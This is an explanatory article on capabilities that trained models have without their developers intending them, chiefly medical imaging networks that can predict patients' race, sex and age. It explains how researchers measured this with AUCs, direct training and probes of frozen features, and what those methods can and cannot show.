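# Unanticipated capabilities in trained models and how they were discovered

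## What it means for a model to have a capability nobody intended

An unintended capability is something a trained machine-learning model can do, or can be made to do with little extra work, that its developers neither aimed at nor expected. The best documented case comes from medicine. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, a task that radiologists generally thought was close to impossible. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have repeatedly drawn hidden abilities out of general-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, sometimes long after release.

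"Having" a capability can mean different things. A neural network that reads X-rays may hold information about race without using it, and a language model may fail a question that it would answer if the question were worded differently.

### What training specifies and what it leaves open

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained and tested networks that look for conditions such as pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They used a sample of 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Each scan has labels for 14 conditions, including effusion. A network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a scan as a grid of pixel brightnesses and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each condition.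 Training compares the score with the label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is repeated many times on 76,205 training scans.

The training objective is the measure of error that the developers choose. For a yes-or-no label, the usual choice is −log *p* when the patient has an effusion and −log(1 − *p*) when the patient does not, where *p* is the network's score. This error is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The formula contains only the score and the label, with no instruction about ribs, hearts or the sort of patient in the picture. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

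What the network learns sits in its layers. The first layers of an image network might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper ones combine these into more complex patterns; as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain, training discovers these patterns and nobody codes them by hand. In the main network that Glocker and colleagues used, the last layer but one produces 1,024 numbers for each scan. These numbers are the network's features. The final prediction layer does something much simpler. For effusion, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

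*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*h*₁₀₂₄ + *b*)

Here the *h*'s are the features, the *w*'s are the weights of the prediction layer, *b* is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. The features have no names, so nobody can tell by looking at *h*₆₀₀ that it stands for fluid, or for age.

Training can preserve information that nobody asked for. A feature that responds to the outline of the chest, for example, might help locate fluid and also happen to differ between men and women, and the training objective does not penalize the extra information. Sometimes the objective even rewards it. In the CheXpert sample, the effusion label appears on 41% of scans from White patients, 42% from Asian patients and 33% from Black patients. A network that could tell these groups apart could lower its training error a little by giving Black patients lower effusion scores, regardless of how their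 lungs looked. That would be a shortcut, a correlation in the training data that a model relies on even though it has no sound bearing on the task.

### Why the label is self-reported race

The race-prediction studies use patients' self-reported race as the label. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that arises from the interaction between how others see a person and how that person identifies. They distinguish it from genetic ancestry, which health research has often confused with race, and point out that people differ genetically more within races than between them. They preferred self-reported race because they were worried about discrimination, which follows social identity. People who make biased medical decisions rarely have information about a patient's genetic ancestry.

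The race label is coarse. The study covered only Asian, Black and White patients. It left out groups such as Native Americans because there were too few of them in the data, and Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them in different ways. Race is unknown for 28% of the CheXpert patients. A network that predicts such a label well has found something in the scan that correlates with how patients describe themselves, but this doesn't show that race is a biological kind. The network may also be predicting the label indirectly, through a confounder such as body build that is linked to both the racial category and the image.

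### How to read an AUC

Most results in this field come as a single number, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC). It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Suppose an effusion model scores six patients. The three who have an effusion get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three who do not get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing every positive patient with every negative one gives nine comparisons:

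| | Negative, 0.5 | Negative, 0.3 | Negative, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.9 | right | right | right |
| Positive, 0.7 | right | right | right |
| Positive, 0.4 | wrong | right | right |

The model ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Turning a model's scores into diagnoses requires choosing a threshold, so an AUC of 0.89 does not mean that the model gets 89% of patients right. With a threshold of 0.45, the example model catches two of the three effusions and raises one false alarm, so it is right about four patients in six. With 0.35, it catches all three and is right about five. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models, but a model can have the same AUC for two groups and still make different errors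 on them. On CheXpert, the effusion model of Glocker and colleagues had an AUC of 0.86 for both White and Black patients, but at one shared threshold it caught 77% of the effusions in White patients and 71% in Black patients. For a label with three categories, such as race in these studies, researchers compute one AUC per group, each time ranking that group against everyone else.

### Four claims about one X-ray model

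Someone who reports that "the model knows the patient's race" could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means for the effusion model | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present in the data | Scans differ with race in some way that a model can pick up | A new network, trained on race labels, predicts race for unseen patients |
| The model has encoded it | The effusion model's 1,024 features still carry that difference | A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on those features while they stay frozen, predicts race |
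| The model uses it | Information about race moves the effusion score | Taking the information away changes the score |
| Someone can get the model to output it | The model names a race when somebody sets it up to do so | It does so reliably, perhaps after a little extra training |

Whether a scan contains information about race depends on the scan, not on the effusion model. Gichoya and colleagues trained a network directly on race labels and reached an AUC of 0.98 on CheXpert, which shows that those scans contain the information. A network trained only on disease labels might still have discarded it. But anything a probe can reliably read from the effusion model's features must have been in the scan, because the model computes those features from the scan alone.

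The gap between encoding and use is easier to miss, and a toy network with just two features makes it visible. Let *e* be +1 if the patient has an effusion and −1 if not. Let *r* be +1 for patients of one racial group and −1 for patients of another. Suppose that training has arrived at these features:

*h*₁ = *e* + *r* and *h*₂ = *e* − *r*

A probe that computes *h*₁ − *h*₂ gets 2*r*, so the network has encoded race perfectly. A prediction layer that adds the two features gets 2*e*, so the effusion score does not depend on race. If the weight on *h*₂ changes from 1 to 0.8, the total becomes 1.8*e* + 0.2*r*, and two patients with the same lungs get different scores because of their race. The features and the probe's result are the same in both versions.

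Glocker and colleagues make a similar argument using coloured shapes instead of patients. They conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses some information. Language researchers had encountered the same problem earlier. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property from models that could not use it for their task. Failed tests can also be misleading. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe's low accuracy may mean that the information is missing or merely that the probe is too simple to find it. If a model's output stays the same after someone removes the information, a redundant copy elsewhere in the network may have preserved the behaviour.

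The effusion model as it stands cannot output a patient's race, because its 14 outputs are all labels from a radiology report. To get race from it, someone has to replace the prediction layer with a new one trained on race labels, which is the same operation as fitting a probe to the model's features. So for a classifier, saying that the model has encoded something is nearly the same as saying that someone can get the model to output it. People can still disagree about how much of the resulting ability was already in the old network and how much the new layer added.

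### Models that answer questions

A language model also learns from a narrow objective, mostly predicting the next piece of text. But its output is text, which can express almost anything, so a user can test whether it can translate Latin or spot a flaw in a computer program by asking it to, without fitting a new layer.

Consistently correct answers to varied questions are good evidence of a capability, though a single correct answer could be luck. Wrong answers are harder to interpret. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A badly worded question can make a model perform poorly even when it has the competence. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show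 the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that testers who skip elicitation may seriously underestimate a model and what skilled or malicious users could get it to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) is stricter, arguing that a statement about what a model can do describes only a testing configuration unless it includes how the testers elicited the capability.

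What a language model encodes can differ widely from what it outputs, though the two nearly coincide in the X-ray model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) recounts repeated findings from probing studies that a model's internal state holds more than its next-word predictions reveal. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared encoding and output directly in four fairly small models. It used probes to try to read from the models' internal states which capabilities a user's request would call for, and it also asked the models to state this in words. The models' answers did worse than the probes. The paper interprets this gap cautiously, because the models might well express the same things under other prompts or after other training.

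### Unintended, unexpected and harmful

The definition at the start requires that the developers neither aimed for the capability nor foresaw it. Usually both conditions hold, but sometimes only one does. Glocker and colleagues found that younger patients clustered together in the features of their disease model, near the scans with no disease. The model had not been trained to sort people by age, but the result surprised nobody because age and illness are so strongly linked. Gichoya and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately trained networks to predict race and were surprised by how well they did it. A disease model that encodes race without being trained to do so meets both conditions.

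Whether a capability counts as unexpected also depends on whose expectations are considered. The radiologists' belief that scans do not reveal race was "widely held, but tacit", according to Gichoya and colleagues, so there was no written forecast for the result to refute. Bengio and colleagues describe substantial uncertainty about which new capabilities will emerge by 2030, so developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, may well expect surprises without foreseeing any particular one.

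An unintended capability is not necessarily harmful. Among the surprising results that Glocker and colleagues list is a network that predicts from knee X-rays how much pain patients feel, which offers a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. Few people foresaw that capability, and most would welcome it. Even race prediction is, for Gichoya and colleagues, "itself not the issue of importance". They worry that a diagnostic model could act on race while the doctors who rely on it cannot see race in the image. They also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that lead to different health outcomes, but they base this on disparities reported in earlier studies, since their own experiments established no new ones. Glocker and colleagues looked for such use in their own disease models and found no strong evidence of it. Their models were nonetheless worse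 at detecting effusions in Black patients, even on a test set balanced for race, age and disease, and they do not rule out a weak link. Both groups agree that the scans contain information about race, but they differ over whether disease models use it. Even a very high AUC for race prediction cannot settle that question.

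## Training a model to predict race, sex or age from a scan

The most direct way to find out whether scans contain information about race, sex or age is to train a network to predict it. Researchers take scans from patients whose race, for example, is known, and use race as the training label instead of a disease. Nothing else about the training has to change. They can even start with a standard network already trained on everyday photographs and fine-tune it to predict the new label.

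Testing takes more care. A network with millions of weights can memorize individual scans, and many patients have several, so researchers split the data by patient rather than by image. If one woman's X-rays were in both the training and the test set, the network could score well by recognizing her. Even with a clean split, if one clinic in a hospital has an old X-ray machine and mostly Black patients, a network could learn to predict race by recognizing the machine. It would then do well on new patients from that hospital and fail elsewhere. Researchers therefore distinguish internal validation, which uses unseen patients from the same source, from external validation, which uses a different dataset.

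### Sex, age and smoking from the back of the eye

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google (2017) applied this method to photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They wanted a quick and cheap way to estimate the risk of heart disease, and doctors can see blood vessels in the retina without surgery. They trained on images from 284,335 patients. Of these, 48,101 came from UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers aged 40 to 69, and 236,234 from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease.

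Their network, a standard design with about 22 million weights, started from random values. They stopped training when its performance on a small separate group of patients no longer improved, which limits memorization, and they averaged the predictions of ten networks trained on the same data. On 12,026 new UK Biobank patients they got these results:

| Attribute | Measure | Network | Baseline |
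|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoking | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | Average error in years | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Average error in mmHg | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| Body-mass index | Average error | 3.29 | 3.62 |

For the last three rows, the baseline is the error from guessing the average for everybody. The network cut the error for age by more than half but barely improved on the baseline for body-mass index.

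Some of this fitted what doctors already knew. High blood pressure, for instance, can leave visible marks in the eye. Nobody had a comparable explanation for sex, and the result "captivated the interest of many ophthalmologists", according to *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020). In a later experiment, ophthalmologists who tried to tell men's retinas from women's did no better than chance, and no better than people without medical expertise, according to theabstract quoted in *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex* (Bownds, 2023).

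Dieck and colleagues also noted that, as of mid-2020, nobody had replicated the finding. Poplin and colleagues had again got an AUC of 0.97 for sex in a second group of 999 new patients, but these came from EyePACS, which had also supplied most of the training images. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), Munk, Kurmann and colleagues trained their own networks on 135,667 retinal photographs from a mixed clinical population. They reached an AUC of only 0.80 for sex and an average error of 6.3 years for age. Age errors are hard to compare between groups because they depend on how widely the patients' ages vary. The AUCs suggest that the signal for sex is real but harder to detect in ordinary clinical photographs.

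Poplin and colleagues also predicted ethnicity, and gave the result one sentence. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of patients for whom prediction and label agree, and *p*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance. About 90% of the UK Biobank patients were White, so a network that always answered "White" would be right about 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero. The network's kappa was 0.60 on UK Biobank and 0.75 on EyePACS. Researchers had therefore predicted something close to race from a medical image years before radiologists took up the question, but the result attracted little notice. When Gichoya and colleagues reviewed the retinal studies, they listed sex, age and cardiac markers but not ethnicity.

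### From unequal diagnoses to a question about race

In radiology, the question grew out of research on errors. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect disease on each of three large public collections of chest X-rays, and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. One output of each model was "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often a model gave this output for patients labeled as having disease.

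Only one of the three collections, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, had race labels. There the models underdiagnosed Black, Hispanic and female patients more often than others, along with patients under 20 and those on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, so the errors were not just random noise. If a group's scans were simply harder to classify, both kinds of error should be more common.

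The pattern did not hold in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where the models underdiagnosed men and patients over 80 the most, although the figure for the oldest group was based on only 37 images labelled "no finding". The institutes' hospital also admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

The Boston result was puzzling because the models had received only the image, with no field for race, sex or insurance. Biased labels or differences in how disease shows up could produce such a pattern. The models might also have been able to tell the groups apart.

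Seyyed-Kalantari and several co-workers had put findings of this kind online in October 2020 and January 2021, before the journal article appeared in December 2021. In July 2021, a larger team that included three of the same researchers posted Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), *Reading Race*, the preprint of the study that Gichoya and colleagues published in May 2022. *Reading Race* opens with the question of how imaging models can produce racial disparities when nobody knows of a reliable sign of race in an X-ray. A Boston Globe article quoted in MIT News' *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* likewise traces the project to an X-ray program that was more likely to miss illness in Black patients.

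Earlier evidence was mixed. According to Banerjee and colleagues, a network built to grade arthritis in knee X-rays had failed to identify patients' race, while another study had distinguished American from Chinese patients by their chest X-rays. Few researchers had tried to predict race on purpose, probably because radiologists do not use it in their work.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT computer scientist and co-author, "actually thought it must be a mistake" when her students showed her the first results, according to IFLScience's *AI can identify race from just X-rays*. Radiologists who heard about the results were "absolutely flabbergasted", one of the authors wrote in the blog post *AI has the worst superpower*.

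### Race prediction in nine datasets

Gichoya and colleagues used nine datasets but relied mostly on three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, with 53,073 patients; CheXpert, from Stanford, with 65,400; and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta, with 90,518. Black patients make up 17% of MIMIC-CXR, 5% of CheXpert and 47% of the Emory collection.

The team trained ordinary networks on these images. The preprint describes tests of several standard designs, which did about equally well, so the choice of network mattered little. For the comparisons between hospitals they settled on ResNet-34, a common image network with 34 layers. They trained one such network per collection and tested each on all three. These are the AUCs for telling Black patients from everyone else:

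| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The diagonal holds the internal results and the other six cells the external ones. The networks performed only slightly worse at a new hospital, and the MIMIC-CXR network did as well in Atlanta as in Boston. A network that relied on patterns specific to one hospital, such as which machine serves which patients, should have done much worse. For White patients the external AUCs ran from 0.947 to 0.975. The lowest external AUCs, 0.914 and 0.915, were for Asian patients when networks from the other two hospitals were tested on the Emory images.

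External validation cannot rule out every confounder, though. If a physical trait differs between racial groups across the whole country, a network can rely on it in every American hospital. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, had already found a prediction that such a trait could explain. Their network predicted from MIMIC-CXR images whether a patient was on Medicaid, with an AUC of 0.70, but ranking the patients by age alone gave the same AUC. Gichoya and colleagues tested whether body build, disease and other factors could similarly explain race prediction, and none came close.

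They then moved on to other parts of the body. Most of these datasets had no Asian patients, so the networks only had to separate Black from White patients:

| Type of scan | Patients in the dataset | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, from a national lung-screening trial | 512 | 0.96 |
| The same CT network on scans from Emory | 560 | 0.87 |
| The same CT network on scans from Stanford | 254 | 0.90 |
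| Mammograms | 27,160 | 0.81 |
| X-rays of the neck, from the side | 997 | 0.91 |
| X-rays of the hand | 691 | 0.87 |

The network scored each slice of a CT scan separately, and averaging the scores for each patient raised the AUC from 0.92 to 0.96 in the screening trial.

These figures are less certain than those for chest X-rays. The trial held back 12% of its patients for testing, only about 60 people, and the Stanford CT set contained just 23 Black patients. The AUC for hand X-rays is 0.87 in the study's detailed results but 0.91 in its summary table. The AUC for mammograms fell from 0.91 in the preprint's main results to 0.81 in the journal version. The mammograms came from more than 27,000 patients, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the lower score. Breast images may contain less information about race than chest X-rays. Still, all of these scores are far above 0.5, for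 body parts as different as the hand and the breast.

### The study that found almost nothing

In an earlier study, Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted to know which patient attributes a diagnostic network might use as shortcuts, and they too began by training networks to predict the attributes directly. On data from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, the networks did poorly at predicting race, coded as Black or not, with an AUC of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79).

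They calculated that interval by bootstrapping. They drew a new test group at random from the real one, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and recalculated the AUC. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. It is wide because only about 9% of the patients were Black, so the test set had at most two dozen Black patients. But its upper end is still far below 0.98, so an unlucky selection of test patients probably does not explain the gap.

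Gichoya and colleagues suggested that the training procedure had hurt the Michigan networks' performance. The networks were trained to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert before they were trained on the Michigan patients, and mismatched labels between the datasets might have caused problems. Gichoya and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the Michigan data, and Jabbour and colleagues had not predicted race on the two public collections.

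The other attributes in the Michigan study cast some doubt on this explanation:

| Attribute | Michigan | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Age, older or younger than about 60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body-mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | not tested | not tested |
| Race, Black or not | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |

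The Michigan networks could recognize sex, obesity or a pacemaker despite the same starting point. However, they also predicted age poorly, even though chest X-rays undoubtedly contain information about it. The networks trained on fewer than 1,000 patients, all gravely ill. That may be enough patients to learn an obvious sign like a pacemaker but too few to learn a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The small training set seems at least as good an explanation as mismatched labels, but no one has run the experiment that would decide between them.

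A low AUC from direct training is poor evidence that the information is absent from a scan, because it shows only that one network did not learn the attribute from one set of examples. Jabbour and colleagues reasonably suspected that their weak signal for race came from correlations with other attributes, since age alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.61 in their sample. With more data, other researchers got close to a perfect score. The failure on knee X-rays calls for the same caution.

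### What radiologists can see

The claim that doctors cannot recognize race in an X-ray rested for a long time on what radiologists believed about their own abilities. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They picked 480 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with equal numbers of each sex, age group and racial category. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, chose a sex, one of five age ranges and one of four racial categories for every image. The radiologists had no practice beforehand, saw only the X-rays and did not know that the groups were balanced.

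The human readers did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and only slightly better than guessing on race. Jabbour and colleagues had called their networks' success at predicting sex somewhat surprising because they considered the task difficult for humans, so the readers' result suggests that experts can misjudge what people can see in a scan.

On the same images, CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, reached an AUC of 0.92 for identifying female patients, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Yang and colleagues fitted a probe to the model's features rather than retraining it to predict race. The 0.78 is therefore only weak evidence of how well a network could do with full training on race labels, and it does not contradict the 0.98 that Gichoya and colleagues reported.

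The comparison was also uneven, because the probe was trained on labeled X-rays and the radiologists received no such training. Yang and colleagues also ran a test closer to the radiologists' situation. They trained no classifier and instead compared each image with sentences such as "The patient's race is Asian". The model's AUCs fell but stayed clearly above chance for most groups.

An experiment on retinas suggests that radiologists might be able to learn to predict race from X-rays. In the experiment, which Bownds describes, researchers used a network to find differences between men's and women's retinas and then taught them to ophthalmologists, who became much better at telling the two apart. People without medical expertise improved as well, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). Specialists can therefore learn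 a distinction that they had never noticed in their careers. But researchers don't yet know what to teach radiologists, because Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature that their networks depended on.

### Research classifiers and products in hospitals

Gichoya and colleagues trained classifiers to predict race using research data with race labels, rather than discovering the ability in a hospital's software. Their main results show that many kinds of scan contain information about race and that ordinary networks learn it easily.

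This was uncomfortable because the US Food and Drug Administration and other regulators were already clearing AI products that work from medical images. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that the study used models "of the kind already deployed in the medical field". Banerjee and colleagues found that the public documents on cleared products did not break down results by demographic group. Regulators also had no strong procedure for discovering that a model could recognize race. Few people had a reason to check. A patient's race is normally irrelevant to whether a bone is broken, and radiologists thought of their work as "race agnostic", as Judy Gichoya explained in an article from Emory University.

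Since then, researchers have trained models to predict these traits from data other than X-rays. MIT News mentions related work in which models identified patients' race from doctors' notes after researchers had removed every explicit reference to it. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) examines whether stained tissue slides also reveal demographic traits, across tissues and disease states. *Extending TotalSegmentator* (2026) presents a free model that estimates sex, age, height and weight from CT and MR scans, to fill in or check records in image archives. On CT scans from outside sources, its age estimates are off by 5.2 years on average.

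Banerjee and colleagues argued that because networks learn race so easily, many diagnostic models have probably learned it too. This is plausible, but their race classifiers don't prove it, because a network trained only on disease labels could have discarded the information.

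## Testing what a disease model has already encoded

To find out whether a disease model has picked up information about race, researchers have to test that model instead of training a new one on race labels. They usually do this by fitting a probe to the model's frozen features. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) covers studies that found problems with this method.

### How to probe a network

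Probing a disease network takes five steps:

1. Train the network to detect disease in the usual way.
2. Freeze it, so that none of its weights can change any more.
3. Remove the prediction layer and attach a new one to the features.
4. Train only the new layer, with the attribute (sex, for example) as the label.
5. Measure the new layer's AUC on patients who took no part in the training.

For an attribute with two values, the new layer is a logistic regression:

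*q* = σ(*v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*₁₀₂₄*h*₁₀₂₄ + *c*)

Here *q* is the predicted probability that the patient is, say, female, and the *h*'s are the frozen features. Training adjusts only the *v*'s and *c*. Apart from the new weights, this is the same formula that the network used to predict effusions. For three racial categories, the layer computes one weighted total *z* per category and turns the totals into probabilities that add up to 1:

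*q*(Black) = exp(*z*(Black)) / [exp(*z*(Asian)) + exp(*z*(Black)) + exp(*z*(White))]

A race probe on 1,024 features therefore has 3,075 adjustable numbers, while a network trained directly on race has millions. The probe can only reweight the existing features and cannot extract new patterns from the scan, so its AUC is usually lower than that of the directly trained network.

### Reading race from a disease network

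Banerjee and colleagues ran this test in their 2021 preprint. They trained a DenseNet-121, a common image network with 121 layers, to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, then froze it and fitted a race probe. They did the same with a network that they had trained to recognize individual patients from their X-rays. The last row of the table shows the same type of network trained directly on race:

| Network | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black | AUC, White |
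|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, then probed for race | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Trained to recognize patients, then probed for race | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Trained directly on race | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The patient-recognition result is hard to interpret. A network can only learn to recognize people who appear repeatedly in its data, so the training and test data presumably included the same patients, and this overlap may have made the race probe more accurate.

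The disease network had received no race labels, yet a simple probe could predict race from its features fairly well. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that networks are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". That goes beyond the evidence. The probe did not test whether the disease scores depended on race. It also did not show that the network had learned about race from its disease training, because the network had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Race may have been partly predictable from the network's features before it was trained on any X-rays.

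The 2022 journal article omits this experiment from its main text and tables. It does list an AUC of 0.75 in connection with disease, but for a race classifier that Gichoya and colleagues trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases.

### The same probe on networks that knew nothing about disease

Glocker and colleagues checked how much of such a result comes from disease training. They fitted race probes to four versions of DenseNet-121 and tested them on CheXpert:

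| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, with disease labels | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only, with disease labels | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The training data for the network trained only on White patients contained no differences between racial groups, and the ImageNet network was not trained on medical scans. Probes for race did about as well on both as on the full disease network. The results for sex were similar, with an AUC above 0.90 for the ImageNet network, the full disease network and even a disease network trained only on men.

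The result for random weights is possible because an untrained network still preserves information about the image. Each of its features is an arbitrary mixture of pixel values. If two scans differ in overall brightness, for example, they will also differ in many of these mixtures, and a probe can search 1,024 of them for a combination that correlates with race.

All four networks therefore encode race. To tell whether disease training put the information there, we need a comparison with a network that hasn't had that training, and here disease training added almost nothing to the AUC. Features useful for telling dogs from cars apparently pick up much of the same signal. Banerjee and colleagues reported no such comparison for their own disease network, so the 0.86 for Black patients can't be credited to its training on disease.

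### Colours and shapes

Even if disease training had raised the score, that would not show that the model uses the information it encodes. Glocker and colleagues distinguish three cases, using a network that classifies objects as blue or orange. Each object is also a cross or a circle, and a probe predicts its shape from the network's features. To put the example into numbers, let *c* be +1 for blue and −1 for orange, and let *s* be +1 for a cross and −1 for a circle.

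| Case | Features of the colour network | Probe for shape | Does the colour answer use shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | *h* = *c* | Fails | No |
| Shared features | *h*₁ = *c* + *s* and *h*₂ = *c* − *s* | Succeeds perfectly | No, since *h*₁ + *h*₂ = 2*c* |
| Correlated tasks | Nearly all crosses are blue, so *c* and *s* almost coincide | Succeeds | It may, and the two are hard to disentangle |

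The shared features work like those in the two-feature toy effusion network. A successful probe rules out separate features, but even a perfect AUC could result from either shared features or correlated tasks.

A probe must still succeed if the disease model uses information about race. The disease score is a weighted total of the features, so if information about race raises or lowers that total, a probe with enough training data can find the same weights and detect the effect. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

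A failed probe would therefore be a good sign about a disease model. But a probe is unlikely to fail on chest X-rays, since even random weights gave AUCs of 0.67 to 0.75.

### Training one network on disease, race and sex

To look for signs that the tasks were correlated, Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. The three tasks shared one set of features, and each had its own prediction layer. The race labels did not improve the diagnoses, as they might have if knowing a patient's race helped to detect disease. The AUC for effusion on CheXpert was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the network trained on disease alone. The combined network also predicted race and sex about as well as networks trained only for those tasks.

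The disease-only network encodes race much more weakly than it could have. A probe on it predicted race with an average AUC about 0.17 lower than the combined network's, and the gap for sex was 0.07. This counts against an objection that Glocker and colleagues raise themselves, that race labels might add nothing because the disease-only network already encodes race so well. If it did, the probe should have predicted race nearly as well as the combined network does. The weak encoding makes heavy reliance on race less likely, although weak information could still shift a score a little.

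Glocker and colleagues also examined the scans' features without a probe, using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the features vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. They plotted 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each racial group, along the first four directions and coloured the points by disease, sex, race and age. In the disease-only network, the first direction separated patients by disease, and the plots showed no obvious pattern for race or sex. In the combined network, the first direction mostly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race.

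PCA always produces directions at right angles, so finding disease and race in different directions means little by itself. The similarity of the racial groups along the direction that separated disease matters more. A statistical test for differences between distributions found no difference between racial groups along the combined network's disease direction, and one, between Asian and Black patients, along the disease-only network's.

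The disease-only network's effusion scores, however, were distributed differently for Black patients than for White patients (*p* = 0.00025) or Asian patients (*p* < 0.0001). The team had balanced the test patients for race, age and disease, so differences in how often the groups have effusions should not explain this. The network might be using race, but systematic errors in the disease labels could have a similar effect, and balancing does not remove them. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that plots of a few directions out of 1,024 can also miss weak associations.

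### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe may also mislead by learning a task from its own training data instead of reading the answer from the features. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the list of numbers that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence.

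For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Cat" might always count as a preposition, for example. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
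| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A linear probe only computes weighted totals, like the race probes above. A probe with a hidden layer first computes intermediate numbers, replaces the negative ones with zero and then combines the rest, which lets it learn much more complicated rules. On the real labels, the probe with the large hidden layer scored 97.3% and the linear probe scored 97.2%. The hidden-layer probe could also learn nonsense labels almost perfectly, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

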